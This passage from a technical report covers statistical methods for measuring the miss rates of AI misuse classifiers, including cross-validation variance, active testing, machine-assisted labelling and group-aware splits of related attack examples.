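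The guarantee also covers a classifier that picks one of the ten trained classifiers at random for each request. A company could deploy this mixture if the classifiers were probes that take little compute. But an attacker could resend the same request until the system picked a classifier that missed it.

Blum and colleagues proposed another method, progressive validation, which starts from an ordinary split. The developer tests the classifier on the first test example, adds that example to the training set, retrains, tests on the second example, and so on. No classifier is tested on an example it was trained on, so the error estimate has the same Hoeffding guarantee as an ordinary test on the same number of examples. The later classifiers are also trained on more data. The extra data helped a great deal in an artificial problem where a single yes-or-no feature among many determined the label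 and a few more examples were enough to find it. The method requires one training run per test example, and its guarantee again covers a random mixture of all the classifiers, not the last and probably best one.

### The margin of error in cross-validation

For an ordinary test set, the variance of the measured error rate is e(1 − e)/m. This formula requires independent errors, so it doesn't carry over to cross-validation with m set to the size of the pool. Any two of the ten classifiers share most of their training examples, and each example helps train the classifiers tested on other parts of the pool. If the pool lacks a common type of attack, all ten classifiers will be worse at catching it.

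Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier trained on 90 examples with 1,000 features each, only four of which affected the label. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65. The resulting intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of cross-validation's variance based on a single run is right on average for every kind of data. This is because one run shows how much the errors differ from each other, but not how far they have all shifted together. If an unusual pool of labelled examples raises every fold's miss rate by three points, the differences between the folds stay the same.

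Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, offered a practical correction for a related method, in which the developer splits the pool at random J times and averages the J test results. If S² is the sample variance of those results, the naive estimate of the average's variance is S²/J. They replace it with

(1/J + m/n) × S²,

where n is the number of training examples in each split and m the number of test examples.

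Suppose a developer makes ten random 90/10 splits of 100 harmful examples, and the measured miss rates have a standard deviation of 9 points. The naive standard error is 2.8 points and the corrected one is 4.1. With 1,000 splits, the naive figure falls to 0.3 points, even though the extra splits reuse the same 100 examples. The corrected figure falls only to 3.0 points, which is also the standard deviation of a miss rate measured on 100 independent test examples when the true rate is 10%.

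The correction assumes that whether a classifier gets an example wrong depends on the example, not on the training set. Results from two test sets drawn from the same pool are then correlated only because the sets share examples, which gives a correlation of m/(n + m). Nadeau and Bengio expect the correction to work for simple models with plenty of data, but not for decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods, which can change a lot when a few training examples change. The corrected variance can be too high or too low.

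More recent methods need either more assumptions or more computing. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) derived intervals that are correct for large samples if the learning method is stable (roughly, if changing one training example hardly changes the classifier). Bates and colleagues point out that this may fail with small samples or many features. Their method, nested cross-validation, runs cross-validation inside part of the pool, compares the result with the error on the rest, and repeats this over many random divisions to estimate how far off cross-validation tends to be. In one simulation with 100 examples, the ordinary intervals excluded the true error 18% of the time and the nested ones 8%, against a target of 10%. The nested intervals were 23% wider and took thousands of training runs.

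### Why a claim about one classifier fits cross-validation badly

Even with a correct margin, cross-validation mostly measures the average error of a training method, while a safety claim is about the one classifier that a company deploys. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and given inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the error of the model actually trained. Cross-validating a different dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes would be just as informative about that model. In their simulations of logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, the estimate tracked the trained model's error only weakly.

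Another difficulty is that the ten classifiers give scores on slightly different scales, so each needs its own threshold, and the company will use none of those thresholds.

Cross-validation is much better suited to choosing between designs, because that choice depends on average error and nobody has to publish the winning design's score. A developer with 2,000 harmful examples could set aside 550 for the test, use cross-validation on the other 1,450 to choose a design, and then train that design on all 1,450. The developer doesn't have to put any harmful examples in a separate validation set, and the test set still gives an exact bound for the deployed classifier.

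### Refitting on the whole pool

After the test, the developer can train the final classifier on all the examples, including the test set. For the invented pool of 2,000 in the previous section, the learning curve predicts that this would lower the true miss rate from 5.9% to 5.4%. The published bound of around 7.6% would still apply to the classifier trained on 1,450 examples.

That bound is usually conservative for the refitted classifier. In another of Bates and colleagues' simulations, with 100 examples and an 80/20 split, the average test error was 33.3%, but the models refitted on all 100 examples had a true error of 28.7%. The interval lay entirely above the true error in 16% of runs and entirely below it in 4%, against a target of 5% for each.

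This is not guaranteed, though. In a regression simulation with 50 examples and 500 features, the tests also overestimated the refitted model's error on average, but the interval lay entirely below the true error in 14% of runs. Ten test points are too few for a normal interval when a few large errors dominate the average. Refitting also adds some variation because the new model differs from the tested one, though Bates and colleagues don't consider this a practical concern. It may matter more for designs whose error varies widely between training runs, as it did for one probe design of Kramár and colleagues.

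Keeping the old threshold is a bigger worry. Suppose 0.1% of benign traffic scored above 0.80 on the tested classifier. The refitted classifier has trained on more attacks and may give slightly higher scores to anything that looks technical. If 0.3% of benign traffic now scores above 0.80, false alarms have tripled. The developer can't fix this by choosing a new threshold on benign examples used in the refit. The classifier has learned to score those examples low, so the threshold would be too low and cause too many false alarms.

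Benign examples are usually plentiful, so the developer can add only the harmful test examples to the training set and hold out the benign validation and test sets. The developer can then use the validation set to choose a new threshold and the benign test set to compute a new bound on the false-alarm rate, which leaves only the miss rate unmeasured.

A bound on the refitted classifier's miss rate would have to come from its own training examples. Training-set bounds combine the training error with a measure of how many different classifiers the training method could have produced, since a method with more to choose from can more easily fit chance patterns in the data. Langford notes in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (2002) that these bounds let every example be used for both training and testing, but are often too loose to be useful. He showed how to combine one with an ordinary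 test-set bound so that the result is never much worse than the better of the two and is sometimes better than both. He tried this on decision trees, which are simple enough that the possible trees can be counted. For a large neural network, the training-set bound would probably add nothing.

For a strong safety claim, it seems better to deploy the classifier that was tested and accept a miss rate half a point higher. If the developer refits anyway, they should state in the published result which classifier they tested.

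### Using one test set many times

Testing several versions of a classifier on the same examples and keeping the best also saves labels, but it makes the chosen version's miss rate look too low. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 10%, on the same 100 harmful examples. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss 4.8 examples on average, so the developer will report a miss rate of about 5%, half the true rate.

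Choosing the best of several versions can also make the upper bound on the miss rate too low. If the true rate is 10%, the exact 95% upper bound falls below it when a version misses four or fewer of 100 examples. This happens 2.4% of the time for a single version, but 38% of the time for the best of 20. Real versions of a classifier tend to miss the same examples, so the bias is usually smaller.

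If the developer fixes the 20 versions before the test, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. Each version then gets a bound with 99.75% confidence, and the 20 bounds all hold at once with at least 95% confidence. For five misses in 100, this raises the bound from 10.2% to 14.4%.

More often, the developer uses each result to decide what to build next. Even if each result is only a pass or a fail, there are about a million classifiers the developer might have tested by the twentieth round. Correcting for all of them would raise the bound for five misses to about 26%.

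The reusable hold-out, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, allows many more rounds of this kind. The developer never sees the held-out examples, but sends each question, such as the miss rate of a new version, to a program. The program checks whether the answers on the training set and the hold-out differ by more than a tolerance, which has some random noise added. If they don't, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hold-out. If they do, it returns the hold-out answer, also with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. The developer can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them draw on the budget.

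This method has drawbacks for a misuse classifier. A neural network often makes almost no errors on its training examples, so the training and hold-out results would differ for nearly every version, and the budget would soon run out. Comparing the hold-out with a separate validation set avoids this, but takes more labels. The noise also has to hide the effect of any single example. One example changes the measured miss rate by only 0.02 percentage points in a hold-out of 5,000, which a little noise can hide. In a hold-out of 50, the change is two points, and enough noise to hide it would make the answer nearly useless. A developer with a few hundred harmful examples is better off choosing versions by cross-validation and using the test set once.

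### Choosing which examples to label

This report has so far assumed that the examples were already labelled. Many developers instead have far more unlabelled text than their experts can read, and can obtain only a fixed number of labels.

Experts can't check only the posts the classifier flags. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) compared the social network's moderation labels with human judgements. Of the posts the service had labelled, 83.7% were unsafe. But in a random sample of all posts, the service had labelled only 22.2% of the unsafe ones. Experts who reviewed only the labelled posts would have judged the system good, because they would not have seen the unsafe posts it missed.

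A random sample of traffic is expensive, however, when almost everything in it is harmless. Stratified sampling is cheaper. The developer sorts the traffic into bands by some risk score, has experts label a larger share of the risky bands, and gives each labelled example a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. The estimated miss rate is

(total weight of harmful examples that the classifier missed) / (total weight of all harmful examples).

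In this invented example, the traffic consists of a million conversations:

| Band | Conversations | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight of each | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 19,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 190 |
| All the rest | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 190 out of 990, or 19%. A plain random sample of 2,200 conversations would probably have contained only two harmful ones, so the sorting has helped a lot. But a single harmful conversation in the bottom band would have counted as 980 and raised the estimate to 59%. By the rule of three, that band could still contain about 2,900 harmful conversations, which would make the miss rate about 80%. The developer would do better to sort the traffic with a different model's scores, because the tested classifier gives its worst misses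 low scores by definition.

The image-sharing company Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant so that every item has some chance. In three policy areas, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violating items into the sample as drawing by views alone.

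Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating. Using the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower for the same 10,000 labels. Without the score, matching that improvement would take more than three times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violating items with low scores then had very large weights. When the researchers made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

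### Why actively chosen training examples can't be the test set

Active learning also chooses examples by score, and the ones it chooses are unusually hard. McEwen and colleagues warn that testing on them gives an error rate that is too high. If the classifier has also trained on them, it may have memorised the answers, which biases the error rate downwards. A developer can't tell from the result which bias is larger.

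Weighting can remove the first bias only if the developer chose the examples at random, with known probabilities. If the developer takes the 500 most uncertain examples, the others have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence. Weighting doesn't reduce the second bias, so the test examples must stay out of training however the developer chose them.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses which examples to label in order to measure a classifier's error. In Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues' *Active Testing* (2021), the developer starts with a finished classifier and T unlabelled candidates, and can have m of them labelled. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each candidate. The developer draws one candidate at random, favouring those the classifier is more likely to get wrong, and asks an expert to label it. The surrogate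 can then learn from the new label before the next draw.

If the i-th draw had probability q of picking the candidate it picked, that candidate's weight is

w = 1 + (T − m)/(T − i) × [1/((T − i + 1)q) − 1].

The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the wrong verdicts, divided by m. When every remaining candidate has the same chance of being picked, q is 1/(T − i + 1), all the weights are 1, and the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Early in sampling from a large pool, a candidate with twice the ordinary chance has a weight of about one half.

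Ideally, the developer would draw only wrong verdicts. If 50 of 10,000 verdicts were wrong and the developer drew one of those 50 at random, q would be 1/50 and the weight would be 0.005, so a single label would give the exact error rate of 0.5%. In practice the developer doesn't know which verdicts are wrong, so the gain depends on how well the surrogate predicts errors. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the classifier as its own surrogate, because its predictions would always match the verdicts being tested. If a misuse classifier were confidently wrong about an attack, the developer would hardly ever draw that attack for checking.

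Kossen and colleagues (2021) found that active testing measured error much more precisely than random sampling on standard image datasets. But when Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison 1,000 times on two image datasets with up to 500 labels, in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, random sampling beat Kossen and colleagues' method on both. They think the surrogate predicted the errors poorly, which made the weights uneven. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose examples and adds a running estimate of how well the method is working, which could warn a developer of this problem.

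None of these methods gives an exact upper bound like the one for a plain random test set. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues proved that their intervals are correct for large samples, but they rely on a normal approximation. If the developer finds no errors, every term in the estimate is zero, so the 2021 method's interval has zero width, like the textbook interval for an ordinary test.

### Adding machine labels

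A language model can label a million examples for the price of a few hundred expert labels, but it makes mistakes, which matter most when harmful content is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that catches 90% of it and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will flag almost twice as much content as actually breaks the rule.

The mistakes can also follow a pattern. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of harmless news comments without the word "you" toxic, but 51% of those that used "you" or similar words four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. If a misuse classifier has the same kind of bias as the machine labeller, the two will make the same mistakes and the classifier will look better than it is.

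Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. Let Z be 1 if an expert finds that the classifier's verdict on an example is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let g be the machine labeller's guess at Z. The developer has L examples with both and U further examples with only g. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate of the error rate as

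λ × (average of g over the U examples) + (average of Z − λg over the L examples).

The first part is the estimate from the machine labels, and the second corrects it by the amount those labels were wrong on the examples that experts checked. If both sets are random samples of the same traffic, the corrected estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, however bad the machine labels are. When λ is zero, it is the ordinary estimate from human labels.

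Bad machine labels affect the variance instead. When U is much larger than L, the variance is approximately

[Var(Z) − 2λ Cov(Z, g) + λ² Var(g)] / L.

If Z and g are positively correlated, the variance is lower than with human labels alone when λ is between 0 and 2 Cov(Z, g)/Var(g). The best λ is the midpoint of that range, which multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Z and g. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance as much as having about five times as many human labels would, but a correlation of 0.5 only as much as having a third more.

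A high correlation is hard to reach when the classifier rarely makes errors. Suppose the machine labeller disagrees with 80% of the classifier's incorrect labels and 1% of its correct ones. The table shows the variance as a share of the variance that human labels alone would give.

| Classifier's error rate | Correlation ρ | Best λ | Variance at best λ | Variance at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 51% | 70% |
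| 0.5% | 0.48 | 0.29 | 77% | 218% |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 94% | about 1,010% |

When the classifier's error rate is 2%, adding the machine labels helps about as much as doubling the number of human labels. At 0.1%, most of the machine labels that disagree with the classifier are wrong, so even the best λ hardly helps, and giving the machine labels full weight makes the variance ten times as large.

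Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found the same danger in data on hate speech, although they were estimating how hate speech varied between platforms, not a classifier's error rate. They combined 300 human labels with labels from each of three language models, using either the model's probabilities or only its most likely answer, which gave six cases. With the equivalent of λ = 1, the estimates were worse than with human labels alone in five of the six. When they first used the human labels to learn how to adjust the model's output, the estimates were better than with human labels alone in all six, with errors 7% to 11% smaller. Using the probabilities gave better estimates than using only the most likely answer every time.

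Machine labels can also guide the choice of examples for experts to label. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues send experts mainly the examples where the machine's answer is likely to leave a large error. This gave more accurate estimates than random sampling in nearly all their experiments. Yue's method for measuring patterns of toxicity in conversations also chooses what humans label, and its intervals were about three quarters as wide as those from uniform sampling with the same predictions. Yue also found that, in the worst case, the 95% intervals from a popular tuned version of prediction-powered inference contained the true value only 55% of the time, because the small uniform samples rarely included the few comments that mattered most.

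A developer can use these methods to track a classifier's error from week to week, when an occasional bad interval does little harm. A plain random test set and an exact bound are still safer for a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, because the result may depend on one or two misses.

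## When examples in the pool are related

The calculations so far assume that test examples are independent, but the usual ways of collecting harmful examples make many of them related. A developer with a few hundred expert-written requests may use a language model to paraphrase and translate them, as Sharma and colleagues did, and end up with ten versions of each. Attack collections often put many requests into the same few templates, or one request into many templates. *Beyond AUROC* describes a published set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that all make the same underlying request and differ in little except the string of characters added to it.

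Examples from the same person also tend to be similar. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) starts from 22,000 Reddit comments labelled for hate speech, and 25 users wrote 1,154 of them. A red-teamer who finds a trick that works will try it on many requests, and the turns of a single conversation share a topic and a speaker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the previous reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

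Related examples cause two problems. Within the test set, they make the error bars too narrow. When they are divided between the training and test sets, they make the measured error too low, and a larger test set doesn't correct this.

### The design effect

Suppose the test set consists of groups of k examples, and the classifier's errors on any two examples in the same group have correlation r. If r is 0, the examples are effectively independent. If r is 1, the classifier gets each group either all right or all wrong.

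As before, one example's score has variance v = e(1 − e). The variance of a group's total is the sum of its k variances and its k(k − 1) covariances, each of which equals r × v:

kv + k(k − 1)rv = kv × [1 + (k − 1)r].

With independent examples the variance would be kv. Different groups are independent of each other, so the variance of the whole test grows by the same factor,

1 + (k − 1)r.

This is the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces to surveys in the 1960s that sampled several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the effective sample size.

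Suppose a test set of 300 harmful examples contains ten versions of each of 30 requests. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 55. With a true miss rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is then 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 300 independent examples. If r is only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 158.

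Writing more versions hardly helps. With 100 versions of each request, the test set would have 3,000 examples but an effective size of 59, and the effective size can't exceed 30/r, which is 60, however many versions are added. The same kind of limit applies when a developer asks a language model to judge one item repeatedly. On one benchmark, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

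The correlation is between the classifier's errors, not how similar the texts look, so two classifiers can have different design effects on the same test set. Even a small correlation can produce a large design effect when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard after sorting about 12,000 questions into four groups by difficulty. The typical correlation was only 0.019, but with about 3,000 questions in each group, that gives a design effect of almost 60. With this taken into account, none of the nine comparisons could establish which model was better.

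### Clustered error bars

The developer doesn't need to know r to get a wider error bar, because the test results contain the information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists use for data of this kind. Let s be an example's score, s̄ the average score and m the number of examples. The squared clustered standard error is

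(ordinary standard error)² + (1/m²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different examples in the same group and counts each pair in both orders. If the classifier misses both examples in a pair, the product is positive and widens the error bar. If it misses one and catches the other, the product is negative.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Two of them, DROP and RACE-H, contain several questions about each passage, and the third, MGSM, has each mathematics question in ten languages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each of its rules. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, which produces school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in templates.

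| Benchmark | Examples per group | Clustered error bar ÷ ordinary one | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (Miller) | 3 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM (Miller) | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates (Qiu) | 10 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| DROP (Miller) | 16 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | 6.3 | 40 |

On the maintenance benchmark, the margin of error on a score of 75% grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Three leading models had scored within a point of each other, so the benchmark couldn't separate them.

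These benchmarks don't test misuse classifiers, but the closest available example shows a similar effect. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that judge whether a coding agent's next action is dangerous. Clearer rules reduced one model's false alarms from 77 to 12 out of 252 harmless actions, a fall of 25.8 percentage points. Treating the actions as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 31 points for that fall. But the actions came from 44 families of similar scenarios, and Beno's interval, which accounted for this, ran from 13 to 41 points.

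Beno got this interval by resampling whole groups, the main alternative to Miller's formula. The developer randomly draws as many groups as the test set contains, with replacement, and calculates the miss rate on the groups drawn. The developer repeats this a few thousand times and takes the 95th percentile of the miss rates as the upper bound.

### When there are few groups

Resampling works badly with few groups, because a handful of groups is too few to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu measured this by drawing many test sets of 100 problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling templates raised this only to 85%.

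Another of Qiu's experiments used test sets of 40 programming tasks each. Intervals computed by resampling whole code repositories contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories. With only one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because every resample was identical and the interval had zero width.

Anglin simulated a text classifier with a true recall of 90%, tested on about 30 texts from each of between 5 and 50 authors. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true recall only about 65% of the time, although the correlation within an author's texts was only about 0.11. Intervals made by resampling authors contained it less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 authors. A Wilson interval worked when it used the effective sample size multiplied by (z/t)², where t is the value from Student's t distribution that replaces z when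 there are few groups. With ten groups and a two-sided 95% interval, this multiplication reduces the effective sample size by a quarter.

Qiu's solution was to estimate r from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the resulting design effect restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%. The pilot needed at least 15 sources to be reliable. A developer could estimate r from the validation set, though r may change when the classifier does.

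Like the textbook interval, all these methods have trouble with a test that finds no misses, which is the result a safety claim often depends on. Such a test also shows no variation from which to estimate r. Suppose the classifier catches all 300 examples in the test set of 30 requests. The upper bound on its miss rate depends on how the developer treats the groups:

- If the developer ignores them, the bound is 1.0%.
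- The exact formula with an effective sample size of 55 gives 5.3%. Kaur advises against this, because the exact method is meant for a whole number of independent trials.
- Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own miss rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. With r at 0.5, the bound is 3.4%.
- Counting each request as a single trial, which the classifier fails if it misses any of the ten versions, gives 30 trials without a failure and a bound of 9.5%.

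The last bound is the highest, but it is the only one of the three corrected bounds that doesn't need a value for r. If the groups are the same size, the share of requests with at least one miss can't be lower than the average miss rate, so a bound on that share also holds for the miss rate. This seems the best choice for a safety claim, unless the developer has a good estimate of r from elsewhere. With this bound, the numbers in the zero-error row of the earlier table refer to groups. Claiming a miss rate of at most 5% therefore takes 59 requests with no misses on any version, even if each request has ten versions.

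### Leakage across the split

Suppose the developer has ten versions of each of 200 requests and splits the 2,000 examples 80/20 at random. A typical test example then has seven of the other nine versions of its request in the training set, and the chance that none of them are there is less than one in a million. The test therefore measures how well the classifier handles new wordings of requests it was trained on, and a larger test set would only measure that more precisely.

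*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how such a test can overstate a classifier's performance. After a random split, a classifier for planted instructions scored 100% in every run, but 70.1% of the test examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example. The classifier scored lower when most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from its training data.

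The most thorough measurement is in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which trained probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples in total. AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appeared in both training and test. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, and AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the chance that the probe ranked a random harmless prompt above a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other language models, AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

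One of the datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. A probe trained on part of Mosscap missed 0.5% of 27,728 other Mosscap attacks, with a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points by the ordinary formula. A probe trained without Mosscap missed 20.6% of Mosscap attacks. In Fomin's setup, every Mosscap example contains the same instructions telling the chatbot to guard the password, so a probe trained on some of them could recognise the rest without learning what an attack looks like.

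Datasets leave strong traces of this kind. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset an example came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so knowing the dataset was often enough to know the label. But the gap was no smaller among datasets that contained both kinds. Accuracy on these, excluding one heavily lopsided dataset, was 12.5 points lower when the probe hadn't been trained on them. Fomin tried seven ways of making the probes rely less on such traces, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

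Templates can give away the label even within one dataset. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited the 5,000 records they had used to test their filter and found that two thirds were texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and one only around benign texts. A rule based only on the wrapper caught 73% of the malicious records with no false alarms, while a rule engine with 93 patterns caught 61%.

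The records trace back to at most 1,286 groups of copies and wrapped versions. Counting only distinct texts without a wrapper lowered the share of malicious records caught by the full filter from 94.8% to 85.8% and raised its false-alarm rate from 11.7% to 21.1%. Resampling whole groups would not have revealed this, because it widened the 95% interval for the share caught only from 94.0–95.5% to 93.7–95.7%, still well above 85.8%. A developer who clusters the error bars but leaves the templates in place therefore still has the larger error, which is in the estimate itself.

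### How to split by group

The developer first has to decide what counts as a group. This is much easier if every example has a record of its seed request, template, author, conversation and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it. A group should contain all the examples that share a feature that new harmful traffic probably won't have.

If groups are too narrow, related examples can still end up on both sides of the split. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of jailbreak at a time. Results were nearly perfect for three types that were variations on claiming special privileges, because training on any two of them prepared the classifier for the third. Performance dropped most on appeals to ethics, which resembled nothing else in the data. Qiu at first made a similar mistake, splitting templates separately within each level of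 difficulty. The easy and hard templates came from the same original questions, so most of the questions in one part also appeared in the other.

An example can also belong to two groups at once, such as a request and a template. Suppose a developer puts each of 100 requests into each of 20 templates, giving 2,000 examples. To test on new requests in new templates, the developer could hold out 30 requests and 6 templates. That leaves 180 examples for testing and 980 for training. The developer must discard the other 840 because each contains either a held-out request or a held-out template, but not both.

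The next step is to look for related examples that the records don't identify. Comparing texts exactly is quick but catches very little. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) used hashes (short fingerprints of a text) to confirm that no jailbreak prompt appeared on both sides of a random split. Changing one character changes the hash, so this check misses near-copies. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that 27% of their records were surplus copies, but removing them changed every rate by less than one percentage point. In Fomin's collection, no attack appeared in two datasets, so removing duplicates could not have closed the gap.

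Finding paraphrases requires comparing meaning. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) converts each prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then counts the pairs of prompts with a similarity above 0.70 and above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. The developer can put any two examples whose similarity is above a chosen cut-off into the same group. If the cut-off is too low, all requests about explosives may end up in one group, and if it is too high, a prompt and its translation may end up in different groups. The best way to choose a cut-off is probably to read a few dozen pairs with similarities just above and below it.

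Then the developer draws whole groups at random for the test set. If a language model is going to write variants, it is best to split the original requests first, then generate variants separately for each side. Beno's study followed most of this procedure. It divided 106 families, containing 2,643 actions, into 62 for development and 44 for testing. Beno later wrote 16 new families as a further check.

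When groups are split at random, every author and every generating model still appears in both the training and test sets, unless the examples were grouped by author or model. The developer should therefore also keep at least one whole source out of training, such as a red-teamer, a generating model or a public dataset. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* has a second split of this kind, with four sources of jailbreaks for training and five others for testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites two other recent evaluations of attack detectors that keep whole datasets out of training. One of them found that standard splits inflate AUROC by several points.

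Finally, the developer should publish the number of groups next to the number of examples, as Miller recommends, and say how it defined the groups. Finding no misses in 300 examples is weaker evidence that the classifier rarely misses harmful content if the examples came from 30 requests, or from three people, than if they were unrelated.

### When a grouped split is too pessimistic

Some developers object that a test that excludes every pattern seen in training underestimates how well a classifier will perform once deployed. Many real attackers copy jailbreaks that circulate online, so the classifier will often encounter patterns it was trained on.

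This objection is fair when the classifier will mostly see the same sources again. Anglin gives the clearest case, in which a researcher uses a classifier only on texts by the people who wrote the training texts. Learning each person's habits then helps, and the researcher doesn't need to split the examples by person. A company that scans for reposts of known material is in a similar position.

A misuse classifier's real miss rate usually falls between the estimates from a random split and a grouped split. Suppose that 70% of harmful traffic follows patterns in the training set, and that the classifier misses 2% of those requests and 20% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 7.4%. A random split of a pool full of variants would give about 2%, and a grouped split would give 20%. Publishing both numbers is more useful than choosing one, because readers can combine them with any estimate of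 how much harmful traffic follows known patterns.

If the safety claim rests on a single test result, it should be the result from the grouped split. An attacker who fails with a known jailbreak can try an unfamiliar one, and the most capable attackers are the most likely to do so. The result from a random split also represents performance on real traffic only if patterns repeat there as often as they do in the pool, which is very unlikely if most of the repetition came from the developer's paraphrasing.

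A grouped split can also give an overly optimistic estimate. Fomin points out that if the datasets were all built in similar ways, leaving one out understates how much worse the classifier will do in deployment. The result on one held-out source is also a poor guide to the result on another. Fomin's probe caught 91% of the attacks in one unseen collection of plainly harmful requests and 43% in another.

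### The 2,000 examples again

For the invented pool of 2,000 harmful examples, the best test size was about 550 and the expected upper bound just under 7.6%. With a design effect of 5, the margin is √5, or about 2.2, times as large:

e + 1.645 × √(5e(1 − e)/m).

| Test examples | Expected bound, independent examples | Expected bound, design effect of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 10.0% |
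| 600 | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| 800 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 9.7% |

The best test size rises to about 750 examples and the bound to about 9.5%. A developer who kept the old test size of 550 would get a bound of 9.6%, only about 0.1 points higher. Ignoring the design effect when reporting the result is a much bigger mistake, because the developer would claim a bound of 7.6%, about two points too low. A 90/10 split now raises the bound by two points, compared with 0.6 when the examples were independent.

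The 750 examples have an effective sample size of 150, which gives only about nine effective misses at this miss rate. With so few, the published bound would probably be somewhat higher than this approximation. The calculation also assumes that the pilot study behind the learning curve was split by group. With a random split, the classifier could score well by recognising variants of training examples, so the curve would start too low and appear to flatten too early.

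A design effect of 5 can describe different kinds of pool. The 2,000 examples might be nine versions of each of 222 requests, with a correlation of 0.5. A test set of 750 then contains about 83 requests, enough for a reasonable clustered error bar. The pool might instead contain 100 examples from each of 20 red-teamers, with a correlation of 0.04. A test set of 750 would then come from only seven or eight people. With eight people, the t distribution makes the margin another 15% wider, and one unusually inventive person could change the result.

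The developer therefore has to choose how many groups to use for training and testing, such as 139 requests for training and 83 for testing, and accept the number of examples that results. An 80/20 split of examples doesn't show whether the test set contains four groups or 200. The developer should also plot the learning curve against the number of groups, since ten wordings of one request usually improve a classifier less than ten different requests do.

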